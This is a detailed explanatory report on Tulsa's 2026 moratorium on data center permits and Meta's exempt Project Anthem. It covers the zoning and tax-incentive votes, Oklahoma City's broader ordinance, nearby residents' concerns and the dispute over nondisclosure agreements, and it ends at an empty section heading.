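# The Tulsa City Council's 2026 Data Center Moratorium and Project Anthem

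## Project Anthem and how Tulsa approved it

In March 2026 Laura Bellis, who represents District 4 on the city council of Tulsa, Oklahoma, proposed a 365-day moratorium on building permits for new data centers. On March 25 the council unanimously passed a shorter version, which runs to December 31, 2026 and exempts Project Anthem, a very large data center that was already under construction on the eastern edge of the city. Four weeks after the vote, Meta confirmed that the project was its own. In November, *Tulsa councilors likely to pass data center moratorium extension* (Potter, 2026) reported that the council was likely to extend the moratorium. *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027* (Tomlinson, 2026) reported the same on December 2, and added that councilors expected to finish new zoning and planning rules by March 31, 2027.

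### Data centers and the bodies that regulate them

A data center is a building that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with their power and cooling equipment. The computers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so the cooling has to run day and night, and operators usually keep generators on site in case the grid fails. Tulsa has had smaller data centers for years. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported in its coverage of the Project Anthem proposal that the company TierPoint operates several in the city. A hyperscale data center serves one large technology company, on a site that often covers hundreds of acres. Google has one at Pryor, in Mayes County to the east, which opened in 2011 and has expanded regularly since.

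Meta intends to use its Tulsa site for artificial intelligence. It would be the company's 28th data center worldwide and its first in Oklahoma, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Meta confirms it's behind Project Anthem data center in east Tulsa* (2026). AI servers draw a lot of power for the space they occupy. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported in August that a small data center full of them can use more energy and give off more heat than an industrial warehouse ten times as big.

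Tulsa's nine councilors each represent one district. They pass the city's ordinances, including every change to the zoning map and the text of the zoning code. The mayor runs the city departments and signs or vetoes what the council passes. GT Bynum was mayor during all of the 2023 and 2024 approvals, and Monroe Nichols has been mayor since December 2024.

City staff in the Tulsa Planning Office advise the council and draft zoning changes. The Tulsa Metropolitan Area Planning Commission (TMAPC), a separate board, hears rezoning requests in public and sends the council a recommendation, which the council may accept or reject. *City Council initiation of zoning code amendments regarding data centers*, a February 2026 Planning Office memo (Miller, 2026), describes the usual process for changing the code, in which staff develop a proposal, take it to the planning commission, and then bring it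 to the council. PartnerTulsa, the city's economic development arm, markets land to companies and works out incentives to attract them, but it has no vote on rezonings or code changes.

Much of the 2026 dispute depends on the difference between a rezoning and a building permit. Every parcel in the city has a zoning class, which determines how the land can be used. A rezoning changes a parcel's class. It requires a public hearing, a recommendation and a council vote, and the new class remains even if the land changes owners. A building permit allows construction of a particular building. City staff check the plans against the codes, and the council does not vote if the zoning already allows the use.

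In March 2026, before the vote on the pause, Councilor Lori Decter Wright asked whether the council would have any say if a data center company bought land already zoned light industrial (IL), the class for businesses with few or no expected effects beyond their own land. "If it's zoned IL, I don't think we do," she said, according to Maranon's *Tulsa leaders consider pause on new data centers*. Refusing new rezonings would not have affected such land. Under the draft ordinance, the city would instead stop accepting, processing and issuing building permits for data center use, with provision for an exception and an appeal, according to the agenda entry reproduced in OK Energy Today's *Tulsa city council asked to implement data center moratorium* (2026).

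### The rezoning of December 2023

The land for Project Anthem was zoned for agriculture until the end of 2023. Its owner was Fair Oaks Ranch, LLC, and Lou Reynolds applied to rezone it to light industrial (application Z-7745). According to the City of Tulsa's agenda entry (2023), the property is south and west of the intersection of East 11th Street and the Creek Turnpike, in Council District 6, and the planning commission voted 9-0 to recommend approval. The application was on a council committee's agenda for December 6 and on the full council's agendas for December 13 and December 20. The council adopted the rezoning on December 20.

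This was the decisive land-use vote for phase one. Once the land was zoned light industrial, a developer could seek permits there without asking the council to rezone it again. The agenda entry lists only the location and the two zoning classes, and does not mention a data center, a company or a project name. Tulsa City Council's *City Council Recap* (2024) for August 7 of the following year states that the December ordinance allowed the construction of a data center known as Project Anthem.

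That bears on an argument that Christian Bengel, the councilor for District 6, has made against the project's critics. In its coverage of Meta's announcement, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) quoted him as telling a reporter in April 2026 that they cannot say they did not know "because it's been in every media outlet." His argument is strong for the spring of 2024, when the council held two public hearings on the project and television and trade reporters covered it. It is weaker for December 2023. A resident who relied on that month's agenda would have learned that some farmland was to become light industrial land, but not what it would be used for.

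### The incentive district of May 2024

The next approval was for an incentive district, which would excuse Project Anthem from 85 percent of its property tax for 25 years. The planning commission unanimously recommended the district's project plan, as city staff had advised. Kian Kamas, PartnerTulsa's executive director, thanked the commissioners for a vote that "paves the way for investment at the Fair Oaks Industrial Park," Data Center Dynamics reported.

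Councilors discussed the plan in committee on April 17, 2024, according to *Tulsa City Council Discuss Potential Tax Incentive For New Data Center* (Bryan, 2024), a report by the television station News On 6. Spencer Mitchell, the city's director of economic incentives, told them the company would have to spend at least $800 million on the data center and provide $25 million of improvements to sewers, water lines and roads. He expected construction to take three years and involve possibly 1,000 people, with about 50 working at the site permanently. The economic development team did not identify the company but said it would likely build elsewhere without the incentive.

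Bengel, who had taken part in the talks about the project, accepted that reasoning. He said the incentive would activate a part of the city where development might not otherwise have occurred. This is the standard argument for tax incentives, and outsiders cannot easily test it because only the company knows where else it would have gone. City staff were also not neutral, because the city was marketing the privately owned site.

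The council held the first of two public hearings that same evening. Tulsa City Council's *City Council Recap* (2024) for April 17 lists the plan's aims, which include putting vacant or underused land to work, enlarging the tax base, and supporting schools and other public bodies by making the exemption partial rather than full. The council held the second hearing on May 1 and passed the ordinance on second reading at the same meeting. Tulsa City Council's *Council Recap* (2024) for that day says the hearing was for citizens' comments and concerns but reports none of them, although it summarizes neighbors' complaints about traffic and missing sidewalks under a separate request to rezone land for townhomes. The recap also says, imprecisely, that the ordinance would make "the City of Tulsa an Incentive District." The exemption applies only to the Project Anthem property and the improvements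 on it.

The agreement that puts the exemption into effect was on the agenda for the same two dates. The agenda entry (City of Tulsa, 2024) lists the parties that gave something up: the city, the commissioners of Wagoner County, that county's health department, the Rolling Hills fire protection district and two school districts, which the council's recap identifies as Catoosa Public Schools and Tulsa Tech. Most of Tulsa lies in Tulsa County, but the city limits reach east into Wagoner County, and Catoosa's schools, not the Tulsa school district, collect tax on the site. The 25 years begin on the date the city activates the district, not the date of the vote.

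The same entry refers to a conditional development and financing agreement between the city, the Tulsa Authority for Economic Opportunity (the public trust that operates as PartnerTulsa) and the developer, a company called Atmoss, LLC. The public could learn little from the name about who would use the building. Data Center Dynamics reported that the newspaper *Tulsa World* had guessed that the company might be Meta, because the size of the investment matched Meta's other projects. Meta did not confirm this until two years later.

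At least three of the councilors who dealt with the pause in 2026 already held seats in the spring of 2024: Bellis, Bengel and Decter Wright. The written summaries do not include how each of them voted on the incentive district. The May 1 recap reports only that the item passed and links to a recording of the vote. The council decided two other items at that evening's meeting by votes of 7-0, which suggests that two of the nine members were absent or not voting for at least part of it. The summaries also give no vote count for the December 2023 rezoning or the August 2024 zoning amendment. Bengel's comments in committee show that he supported the incentive. The summaries do not show whether Bellis and Decter Wright backed or opposed the project, and their positions cannot be inferred from their later support for a pause or from the passage of all three measures.

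### The zoning amendment of August 2024

When the council rezoned the Project Anthem land, the zoning code had no definition of a data center. In committee on July 31, 2024, councilors considered an amendment to add one. Tulsa City Council's *City Council Recap* (2024) for that day describes the amendment as a response to "concerns and questions" after the Project Anthem rezoning, and says that a clear definition would better reflect how data centers operate. The recap does not identify who raised the concerns. The council approved the proposed amendment on August 7.

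The council approved the proposal in August and enacted the ordinance, ZCA-31, in November. The ordinance went to committee on October 16 and appeared on the council's agendas for October 30 and November 6 (City of Tulsa, 2024). Miller's memo dates its adoption to November 6.

ZCA-31 added data centers to the code as a type of "Low-Impact Manufacturing and Industry." It also added a provision on data centers to the section on parking exemptions and credits, and amended the rules for wireless communication facilities. Its section on design rules along the river was unrelated to Project Anthem. The definition, which Miller's memo quotes in full, covers one or more facilities used to house, operate, maintain and replace computer systems. It includes cooling systems, power supplies, equipment that transforms and distributes electricity for use on the site, private communication towers and security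 devices. It sets no size threshold or size categories, so a server building on a single lot and a campus of several hundred acres are the same use.

The choice of category mattered more than the wording. Low-impact uses are those that, in normal operation, generate no noticeable noise, smoke, particulate matter, odors or vibration beyond their own land. By placing data centers in this category, the council treated data centers in general as having no such off-site impacts and left them among the uses allowed on light industrial land. To build one there, a company did not first have to show the council that its own project would be quiet.

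In the memo, Miller explains the choice by what the city knew at the time. Tulsa's data centers had historically been smaller, Miller wrote, and did not generate the potential impacts that people now associate with large new ones. That is accurate about the earlier data centers, but it fits awkwardly with the council's own account of why it wanted a definition. The council took up the amendment because of Project Anthem, and its members had heard in April that the project meant at least $800 million of construction on 340 acres. They may well have known little about how such a place sounds from across the road, but they knew that one was coming.

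### The site and its two phases

Phase one covers 340 acres on the west side of the Creek Turnpike at 11th Street. It is part of the Fair Oaks Industrial Park, which Data Center Dynamics describes as a 2,000-acre site within a planned development of about 5,000 acres. The project's reported cost has risen since the hearings. City staff put it at $800 million or more in 2024, and by August 2026 the Tulsa Flyer put it at $1 billion.

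Phase two was a proposal to expand onto about 375 more acres to the west. A March 27 article in the Tulsa Flyer (2026) called Project Anthem a 375-acre data center, but further down gave 375 acres as the size of the additional land that the developers wanted to rezone. The second description is correct, because KRMG's *Company behind Project Anthem data center withdraws Phase 2 rezoning request* (2026) gives 375 acres as the size of the phase two application alone, for land near East 11th Street and South 193rd Avenue. For phase one, Bryan gave 340 acres when he covered the council's discussion in 2024, and Maranon gave about 340 in 2026. The city's agenda entry for the 2023 rezoning states no acreage, so the phase one figure rests on their reporting. Both phases together would have covered about 715 acres, or more than a square mile.

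OSU Extension, the public outreach service of Oklahoma State University, advises communities considering a data center proposal to ask how many phases the developer plans and what triggers the approval of each. In Tulsa, phase two needed its own planning commission hearing and council vote because its land was still zoned agricultural, while the phase one land had been zoned light industrial since 2023. On March 18, 2026, a week before the council adopted the moratorium, the commission put off its decision on phase two until April 1.

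The council exempted both phases from the pause, as the television station KJRH reported. *Oklahoma Moratoria*, an online inventory of such measures in the state, describes the exemption more precisely as covering phase one and one pending zoning case for phase two. The exemption let phase one keep obtaining permits for land with the right zoning. For phase two, it only allowed the zoning application to be heard, and the developer withdrew that application before April 1.

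Work on phase one began before the council voted on the moratorium on March 25. Public Radio Tulsa dates the start of construction to early 2026, and Maranon described the project as already under construction while the councilors were still discussing a pause. A *Tulsa Flyer* photographer also photographed the construction site on March 23. The ceremonial groundbreaking took place in April, during the moratorium and in the same month that Meta confirmed its role.

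### Project Clydesdale

Project Clydesdale, a second large data center that often comes up in the same debate, is under construction near Owasso, a city north of Tulsa. Like phase one of Project Anthem, it is exempt from the pause because it was approved before the vote, the Tulsa Flyer explained in April.

Reports differ on whether Project Anthem is in Tulsa. The Tulsa Flyer (2026), reporting on the March 25 vote, placed it in "north Tulsa." Bryan, in *Data Center planned for north Tulsa County on 500-acre pasture*, placed what is almost certainly the same project, by the developer Beale Infrastructure, in the county. That data center would draw City of Tulsa water from a 48-inch main already on the site, while its nearest neighbors use a rural water system. Its property taxes would benefit Owasso's schools.

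This evidence does not establish whether the land is inside the city limits. A city main can serve customers outside the city, and Project Anthem's own taxes show that school districts in the area do not follow municipal boundaries. The rural water supply next door weakly suggests that the land is in the county, outside the city. The moratorium would not apply to the project in either case, because a Tulsa ordinance on building permits would have no force outside the city limits, and the earlier approval exempts the project if it is inside them.

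## How the moratorium was proposed, changed and adopted

### The zoning review of February 11

The moratorium began as a formal review of how the zoning code classifies data centers. The council voted unanimously on February 11, 2026, to start the review, with 120 days for research and analysis, according to Orr's *Tulsa City Council initiates reevaluation of data center zoning as industry expands*. Bellis had requested it after learning that a developer wanted the city to change its noise ordinance. After the review, any zoning amendments would go through the usual steps at the planning commission and the council, according to the council's February recap.

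The review changed no rules, and companies could still apply for building permits on the existing terms. The 120 days, counted from the vote, would end on June 11 and covered only the research. For the 2024 amendment, the steps after that took three months, from the council's approval of the proposal to enactment. At roughly that pace and without delays, new rules would have been ready around the middle of September 2026.

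Bellis said she was already exploring whether the city could legally halt construction during the review, Orr reported.

### The first reading on March 11

Four weeks later Bellis brought the council a draft ordinance for a 365-day moratorium. The City of Tulsa filed it as item 26-196 and listed it for the Urban and Economic Development Committee and the full council on March 11, and for the full council again on March 25. The March 11 council meeting was a first reading, which introduces an ordinance before the council votes on it at a later meeting. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) first reported in its preview that the council would vote at that meeting, then corrected the story. City staff attached a fact sheet on Project Anthem, a map of data centers and an article about Georgia's tax breaks for the industry to the item.

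Councilors were open to the idea from the start. They discussed a pause of six months to a year, and none opposed it outright, though some wanted to hear from more of the people it would affect, Maranon reported.

The halt on accepting, processing and issuing building permits would affect projects at every stage of permitting. Companies could not file new applications. City staff would stop reviewing applications already filed and would withhold permits for plans they had finished reviewing. The title covers permits for the use of property as well as for construction, so the halt would also apply to a company converting an old warehouse if the work needed a building permit. A warehouse conversion prompted the moratorium that Pawhuska, a small city northwest of Tulsa, adopted in April, according to *Oklahoma Moratoria*.

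Ground News' *Tulsa City Council to consider data center moratorium* (2026), which carries a summary of KJRH's report, instead describes the proposal as a moratorium on "agreements" to build new data centers. An agreement is a contract, such as the one the city made with Atmoss on financing and development for Project Anthem. A company that wants no city incentives may be able to build without one, but it still needs a permit. A halt on agreements alone would have left open the light industrial route that worried Decter Wright.

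The draft's title refers only to "Data Center use," which the zoning code defines without a minimum size. Read literally, the draft would have stopped even a small company from putting up a single server building. The Tulsa Flyer described it as a moratorium on hyperscale data centers, which were certainly Bellis's main concern. After the vote, however, Bellis also described the moratorium broadly, saying in an interview for The Frontier's *Why Tulsa is hitting pause on data centers* that no new permits could be pulled for data centers during the pause.

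The draft's exception was probably for phase one of Project Anthem. The title does not describe the exception, but KJRH later reported phase two's exemption as a change and took phase one's for granted. An appeal process lets an owner argue that the pause should not apply to a particular project, and it offers some relief to small operators caught by a rule aimed at large ones.

Finally, the draft had an emergency clause, so the ordinance would take effect at once instead of after a waiting period in which companies could file applications. Oklahoma City's mayor, David Holt, raised this risk in April, when his own council considered delaying its moratorium by two weeks. He said a thousand data centers would apply in the meantime, as quoted in Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council puts hold on data centers to study electricity, water use* (2026). In Tulsa, anyone could still apply during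 the two weeks between the first reading and the vote, but there is no sign of a rush. Project Anthem was the only major data center in the pipeline in Tulsa County when the council voted, according to Morgan's *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*. That count evidently leaves out Project Clydesdale, which was already under construction.

### The committee meeting and the vote on March 25

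The draft moratorium was still 365 days long when councilors met in committee on the afternoon of March 25. Phil Lakin, who represents District 8, asked Bellis to cut it to 90 days and let the council extend it if the planners needed longer, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported. Lakin worried that a year-long pause would discourage business.

A 90-day moratorium would have ended on June 23, only 12 days after the research phase of the zoning review was due to finish. The planning commission and the council could hardly have held their hearings and votes in that time, so the council would almost certainly have had to extend the moratorium. Lakin had allowed for an extension. The two proposals differed mainly in which side would have to win another vote, since supporters would need one to extend a short moratorium and opponents would need one to end a long moratorium early.

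Bellis changed her proposal to nine months, which she told the Tulsa Flyer was "a reasonable compromise." She mainly wanted the Planning Office to have time to form recommendations and take them through the official process. Judging by the pace of the 2024 amendment, nine months would leave about three and a half months to spare. Decter Wright and Bengel supported nine months in the afternoon session. Jackie Dutton, the councilor for District 3, told the people who spoke in favor of the pause that she would "support a moratorium indefinitely" if she could.

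Nineteen people spoke that evening, all in favor of the pause. KJRH reported nearly two dozen supporters in the room. The turnout shows that the pause had committed supporters, but it is a poor measure of opinion in Tulsa because the speakers chose to come and some were from outside the city.

Councilors spent about half an hour of the meeting on two changes to the text, KJRH reported. One set December 31, 2026, as the latest end date. The other added phase two of Project Anthem to the exemption. The council then passed the ordinance unanimously. Lakin told The Frontier that the vote was unanimous because of the compromises, and that it had been important to him that projects already in the pipeline could continue.

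### What the council adopted

The table compares Bellis's draft with the version the council passed. The entries for the draft come from its title, which gives no details of the exception.

| | Draft of March 11 | Version passed on March 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits affected | Building permits for data center use | The same |
| Length | 365 days | 281 days, counted from the vote |
| Latest end | March 25, 2027, if it had started on the day of the vote | December 31, 2026 |
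| Early end | Not in the title | When the council adopts new zoning rules for data centers |
| Project Anthem | An exception, probably for phase one | Phase one and phase two exempt |
| Planning Office reports | Not in the title | About every 60 days |

The moratorium ends on a fixed date, 281 days after the vote, but news reports gave its length in different ways. The Tulsa Flyer called it nine months, which would end on December 25. KJRH said about 270 days, a figure Lakin also used, which would end on December 20. Both are reasonable approximations. The headline on Morgan's story said the moratorium would last a year, though the story gave the correct end date.

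The compromise cut 84 days from the 365-day pause in Bellis's draft. Tomlinson reported that the new rules would be finished on March 31, 2027, six days after the longer pause would have ended, so Bellis's estimate of the time needed was close to what councilors now expect. The longer pause might still have needed an extension, because planners with a later deadline might also have finished later.

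The early end gave councilors who wanted a short pause part of what they wanted. If the council adopted new zoning rules in September, the pause would end that month. The reports were meant to let councilors follow the work during the pause. At exactly 60-day intervals, they would have been due on about May 24, July 23, September 21 and November 20. By late August, when two should have been ready, the Planning Office had produced one, which the Tulsa Flyer obtained through an open records request.

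The effect of the exemption for phase two is less clear. Judging by its title, the moratorium was a halt on building permits, which would not have prevented the planning commission from hearing the rezoning case on April 1. If the exemption covered only that case, as *Oklahoma Moratoria* has it, councilors may just have wanted to make sure the hearing could go ahead. Tulsa Flyer and KJRH reporters described phase two itself as exempt. In that case, if the council had approved the rezoning in, say, May, the developer could then have applied for building permits without waiting for the end of the year. Bellis's account to The Frontier fits this second reading better, because she said phase one was still moving forward, "and potentially phase two, depending on future approvals."

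The rezoning could have failed under either reading, because city staff had recommended that the planning commission deny it. The developer withdrew the application, so the question never had to be settled.

### Whether the mayor signed it

After the vote the ordinance went to Mayor Monroe Nichols. Morgan reported that Nichols would decide whether to sign it when it reached his desk. The available evidence does not establish that he signed it. *Oklahoma Moratoria* describes a failed attempt in April to retrieve a signed and numbered copy from the city's online council documents.

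The ordinance became law. The Tulsa Flyer reported in August that it had taken effect on March 25. City staff were by then working on the zoning reports it required, and councilors spent the end of the year preparing to extend it. It is therefore very unlikely that a veto stood, but it is unclear whether Nichols signed the ordinance or let it become law without his signature. The starting date is also slightly uncertain. If the ordinance reached Nichols after the night of the vote, March 25 may be the date the council passed it rather than the date it took legal effect, in which case the pause would be slightly shorter than 281 days.

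### Oklahoma City's broader ordinance

Oklahoma City adopted its own moratorium on April 21, 27 days after Tulsa. City manager Craig Freeman (2026) requested it in a memo. Much of the wording follows Tulsa's, including the appeal process and the emergency clause. It also ends on the same date, December 31, 2026, or earlier if the council amends the zoning code, according to the City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Unlike Tulsa's, Oklahoma City's council introduced and passed the ordinance at a single meeting, so companies had no two-week interval to apply.

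The main difference is that Oklahoma City also stopped rezoning requests. A company that bought farmland in Tulsa in May 2026 for a hyperscale data center could have applied to rezone it, gone before the planning commission and won the council's approval during the moratorium. It would then have had to wait for a building permit. In Oklahoma City, staff would not have accepted a similar rezoning application unless the company won an appeal.

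The two cities' zoning codes help explain the difference. In Tulsa, the council had least control over building permits on light industrial land. Oklahoma City had no zoning category for data centers. The Oklahoma City Free Press reported that the city had handled its few existing ones as planned unit developments, a type of zoning written for a particular site. Rezoning was an important route to approval for new projects there, and a halt on building permits alone would have let companies keep negotiating terms for their sites before the city had general rules.

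Tulsa's narrower text still allowed rezonings, so a company could have used the pause to get its land zoned light industrial and then applied for a permit as soon as the pause ended. New rules might have covered the project, depending on when the council adopted them and how they treated land already rezoned. The council votes on every rezoning, however, so it could have prevented this without a moratorium by refusing the application. Residents who objected to a project still had to watch for rezoning cases and attend the hearings, as they would have without the pause.

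Oklahoma City's text soon caused its own problems because it explicitly covered expansions as well as new data centers, regardless of size. At the April 21 meeting, Trevor Francis, who was overseeing an expansion at the Expand Energy campus, told the council that the pause would block his permits. On May 19 the council voted 7-2 to let data centers that use up to 75 megawatts apply again, and it exempted two sites by name, one of them on the Expand campus. A city lawyer said 75 megawatts is near the threshold for a hyperscale data center. Dozens of employees of data center companies and their suppliers attended, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council’s data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism* (2026), a very different crowd from the one in Tulsa on March 25.

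JoBeth Hamon, one of the two councilors who voted no, objected to naming particular properties. She argued in KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions* (2026) that the owners could have asked the Board of Adjustment for an exemption. Her objection partly applies to Tulsa too, since the council there exempted Project Anthem by name. The cases differ in that phase one of Project Anthem was already under construction. Stopping its permits would have interrupted a project that the city had spent more than two years approving, though this reason for an exemption did not apply to phase two.

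After the May amendment, each city's moratorium was stricter than the other's in some ways. Oklahoma City still blocked rezoning for the largest projects, which Tulsa did not. Companies could apply for building permits for small data centers in Oklahoma City, while the title of Tulsa's ordinance included no exemption based on size.

Oklahoma City had also exempted two pending rezoning cases when it passed the ordinance, much as Tulsa had exempted phase two. According to KTOK's *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026), the Oklahoma City council approved a rezoning in the fall for a Beltline Energy project that had applied before the moratorium, and then extended the pause through 2027.

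## What people living near the site said

The moratorium changed little for the people living closest to Project Anthem, because phase one was exempt and construction continued. Few of them spoke publicly. Most of the residents reporters quoted by name live elsewhere in east Tulsa. Their distance from the site matters in weighing what they said, because higher electricity bills or strain on the city's water would affect households miles away, while noise from cooling equipment and generators would mainly affect the nearest homes.

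### The nearest neighbors and other east Tulsans

Bob Townsend, who lives across the street from phase one, told KJRH in March 2026 that he had bought his property the previous May, knowing that the city had already approved the data center. He wanted a pause long enough for people to learn the long-term effects on the economy, their own finances and water, but he did not want to stop such projects altogether. He said there was no way he would support phase two, which would put a second data center within about a mile of the first.

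Many other homeowners in the neighborhood told KJRH that they opposed the project but did not want to appear on camera. The station did not report how many there were or their reasons. Townsend may well be more accepting than most people on his street, since he chose to buy next to a planned data center, while anyone who bought there before the December 2023 rezoning was buying near farmland.

Cheyenna Morgan, the resident who appears most often in news coverage of the project, lives about three miles from the site, according to a March 27 report by the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Mummolo put the distance at a couple of miles in *Tulsa resident wants more public input on rezoning for data centers*. Morgan, who uses both she and they as pronouns, is a citizen of the United Keetoowah Band of Cherokees. She has lived with her son in Rolling Hills, a neighborhood of 1960s and 1970s houses, since 2018.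 She worried mainly that the data center would use too much city water and cause pollution. She was also concerned about its appearance, its energy demand and the secrecy about who was behind it.

Morgan is a neighbor and a political organizer. She ran for the District 6 council seat in 2020 and is a coordinator for the coalition Stop Data Colonialism. When a developer proposed Project Clydesdale, she emailed all nine councilors to ask for a moratorium, the Tulsa Flyer reported. She and two other activists held town halls around the city. She also talked to neighbors across Rolling Hills and said they had many concerns. Her account of those conversations is useful, but people who disagreed with her had less reason to attend her events or talk to her at length.

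Joseph Bañuelos, who grew up in east Tulsa, went to one of Morgan's workshops in early March. He told the Tulsa Flyer that data centers harm the community without enriching it: "There's no benefit. There's no perk. There's no pro." That is too sweeping, since the project came with improvements to roads, sewers and water lines, but it reflects a common complaint that people in east Tulsa would live with the building while most of the gains went elsewhere.

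Buchanan Dowling, a local electrical engineer, was mainly worried about phase two. He expected loud noises and generators to make life "hell" for the handful of people living next to an expanded site. His work gives him some familiarity with the equipment, but the Tulsa Flyer reported no measurements or calculations behind his prediction.

### The March 12 meeting

Linda Allegro, a community organizer, thought that residents of the largely Hispanic east side needed a meeting closer to home. She asked three groups that campaign on Indigenous environmental justice to hold one: Honor the Earth, the Indigenous Environmental Network and Stop Data Colonialism. The groups had been holding town halls about data centers in Tulsa since August 2025. They held this one on the evening of March 12 at Pancho Anaya, a venue in east Tulsa, with an interpreter and fact sheets in Spanish, according to the Tulsa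 Flyer (2026).

Allegro said she often heard that people on the east side were afraid to go out because of increased immigration enforcement, and she did not think organizers could expect them to come downtown. Some of the people with the most at stake may therefore have been missing from the public hearings at City Hall, and their absence is weak evidence of whether they favored the project.

Janeth Bernal, who lives in the area with her partner and their three-month-old child, knew little about Project Anthem before the meeting. She worried most about the water her family drinks and showers with, and asked how the data center would harm them. She was asking about the water's safety as well as the amount, which was the more common subject of debate. Joseph Baker, a tech worker in east Tulsa, already knew about the project. He did not want community resources to go toward it, and said it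 was taking power from people and driving up costs.

Jordan Harmon, a policy specialist with the Indigenous Environmental Network, hoped residents at the town hall would learn about the project's effects on water and land values and about their power to stop it. Phase one already had its zoning and tax exemption by then, so public pressure had a much better chance of stopping phase two than phase one. The town hall was also a campaign event, and attendees heard mostly from opponents of the project. The organizers had no plans for another town hall on the east side, though Harmon expected them to keep the community informed.

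### What residents had experienced and what they feared

Most of these objections were predictions, since the data center was due for completion in 2028 and nobody in Tulsa had yet experienced its cooling noise or water use. Baker spoke of costs as already rising, but the data center was still under construction and could not yet have been drawing power for its servers. His comment makes more sense as a criticism of data centers in general, or of what utilities spend to prepare for them.

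Some residents worried that phase two would lower property values and change the character of the community, the Tulsa Flyer reported in its coverage of the March 18 planning commission meeting. At least one buyer, Townsend, was willing to live beside phase one. It is unclear whether he got a discount without knowing what he paid and what the house would have cost with no data center across the road.

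Neighbors took time off work to attend the March 18 meeting, which began at 1 p.m. on a Wednesday. The developer's attorney asked for a two-week delay, and the 13 people who had signed up to speak could then comment only on the delay, according to *TMAPC delays decision on controversial 375-acre 'Project Anthem' expansion* (Orr, 2026). Robert Ross, one of the speakers, said two weeks would not change how residents felt. Morgan complained that having to ask for time off and drive downtown again was "really not accessible to your average citizen," according to KJRH's *Tulsa delays Project Anthem rezoning vote amid community concerns*.

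Neighbors could also already judge the construction for themselves. Joe Cash, who lives in Coweta, southeast of Tulsa, flew a drone over the site in the spring, and Mummolo wrote that his images showed remarkable progress. *Tulsa forum examines impact of AI data centers as major projects expand* (Lyon, 2026) reported that the project was still taking shape in early August. None of the residents whom reporters named described blasting, dust, heavy traffic or noise from the Project Anthem site. Bengel acknowledged public concerns about data center construction, but he was speaking generally.

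This does not prove that the construction has been quiet. Reporters did most of the interviews in March and April, only a few months into the work, and Townsend was the only person across the street they quoted by name. Neighbors who had complaints later may not have talked to a reporter.

### Support for the project

News coverage of the project did not name any neighbor who welcomed it. KJRH's *MIXED REACTIONS* quoted two people from the community, Harmon and Morgan, both opponents. Orr reported that the Planning Office had received 51 emails about phase two by the March 18 meeting, and that 50 opposed it. The other email may have been supportive or neutral.

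Project Anthem probably had some supporters in east Tulsa. Allegro complained to the Tulsa Flyer that some Latino leaders were "on board with the data centers," but did not name them. Bengel, who represents the area, has consistently backed the project. The most visible enthusiasm came from the governor and business. In *Meta makes splash in Tulsa*, an article for the Tulsa chamber of commerce, Rhett Morgan (2026) wrote that Meta would soon bring opportunities to local companies.

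The people who emailed the planners, like the crowd at the March 25 vote, chose to take part, so the emails probably exaggerate how one-sided opinion was. An informal poll that the television station FOX23 ran in August has a similar weakness. The station asked its social media followers how they felt about data centers after officials and utilities had promised to protect customers from the costs. According to Lyon, more than 70 percent of nearly 400 votes were against data centers. The poll was about data centers in general, and there is no way to tell how many voters lived near Project Anthem.

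### The undisclosed company and the non-disclosure agreements

Many residents objected to the secrecy as much as to the building. In March 2026, with construction under way, PartnerTulsa still had not disclosed who was behind the project. City documents named only Atmoss, LLC, which is registered in Delaware. The *Tulsa World* and *Construction Equipment Guide* had both linked Meta to the project before construction began, but its involvement was unconfirmed.

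The Tulsa Flyer reported in March that Bengel and other city officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with the developers behind Project Anthem, promising to keep certain information secret. A month later, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) described Bengel's agreement as one with Meta. The newspaper did not report when he signed it or what it covered.

Economic development officials defend nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) as a normal part of recruiting companies. John Feary, the city manager of Claremore, northeast of Tulsa, said a fast-food chain, for example, does not want competitors to know where it is looking at property. He also said a city may work with a company for two years before the project falls through, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Where you want to put your data center is not a trade secret* (2026). Mike Fina, who directs the Oklahoma Municipal League, said a company first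 asks whether a city has enough power, water and sewer capacity. If so, it typically asks officials to sign an NDA and then tells them who it is. If Project Anthem followed this pattern, Bengel knew about Meta well before his constituents did.

This defense is strongest while a company is still choosing between sites. It is much weaker for Project Anthem after the spring of 2024, when the location, size and tax exemption were public and competitors could already see them. Meta may have had other reasons to stay anonymous, such as its plans for more land, but officials did not give the public a specific explanation.

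Jeremy Telman, a law professor at Oklahoma City University, doubted that these agreements were mainly about trade secrets, since a data center's location is just a plan the company would prefer not to disclose. Mark Thomas of the Oklahoma Press Association accepted that negotiations may need temporary secrecy, but told Public Radio Tulsa that the public should know how much tax money officials are giving away. Tulsa partly met that standard, since residents could find out in 2024 how large the tax exemption would be, but not which company would benefit.

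Agreements elsewhere in Oklahoma varied too much to suggest what Bengel's covered. In Claremore, even the existence of the agreement was secret. Google's agreement with Sand Springs, west of Tulsa, acknowledged that the state's Open Records Act still applied, according to The Frontier's *All the details on data center secrecy deals Oklahoma communities have signed*. It is also doubtful that companies could enforce all of these agreements. The Frontier reported that Reginald Armor, an assistant district attorney in Wagoner County, advised in October 2025 that they were essentially unenforceable against public officials, and that no county official or employee signed the one he had reviewed. That agreement came from a different developer, but Wagoner County was one of the parties to Project Anthem's tax exemption.

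Cities can attract data center proposals without promising secrecy. Public Radio Tulsa reported that the developer Beltline Energy had nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with officials in Yukon and Luther, but Oklahoma City said it had signed none for Beltline's projects there. In Broken Arrow, just southeast of Tulsa, city manager Michael Spurgeon said in a city statement that nobody had asked the city to sign an NDA about a potential data center and that it would not sign one. Beale Infrastructure, which used NDAs in several Oklahoma cities, told The Frontier that the agreements can hinder the communication it wants with communities.

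State lawmakers took up the issue but had not settled it by the summer. In March 2026 the Oklahoma House voted 82-0 for a bill that would bar anyone from requiring public officials to sign certain NDAs, according to OK Energy Today's *State House supports bill to stop data center non-disclosure agreements* (2026). Officials could still have signed voluntarily. A stricter bill, which would have prohibited officials from signing NDAs related to their public duties, never got a hearing. The Frontier later reported that efforts to ban or limit the agreements had so far failed.

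### The unveiling on April 21

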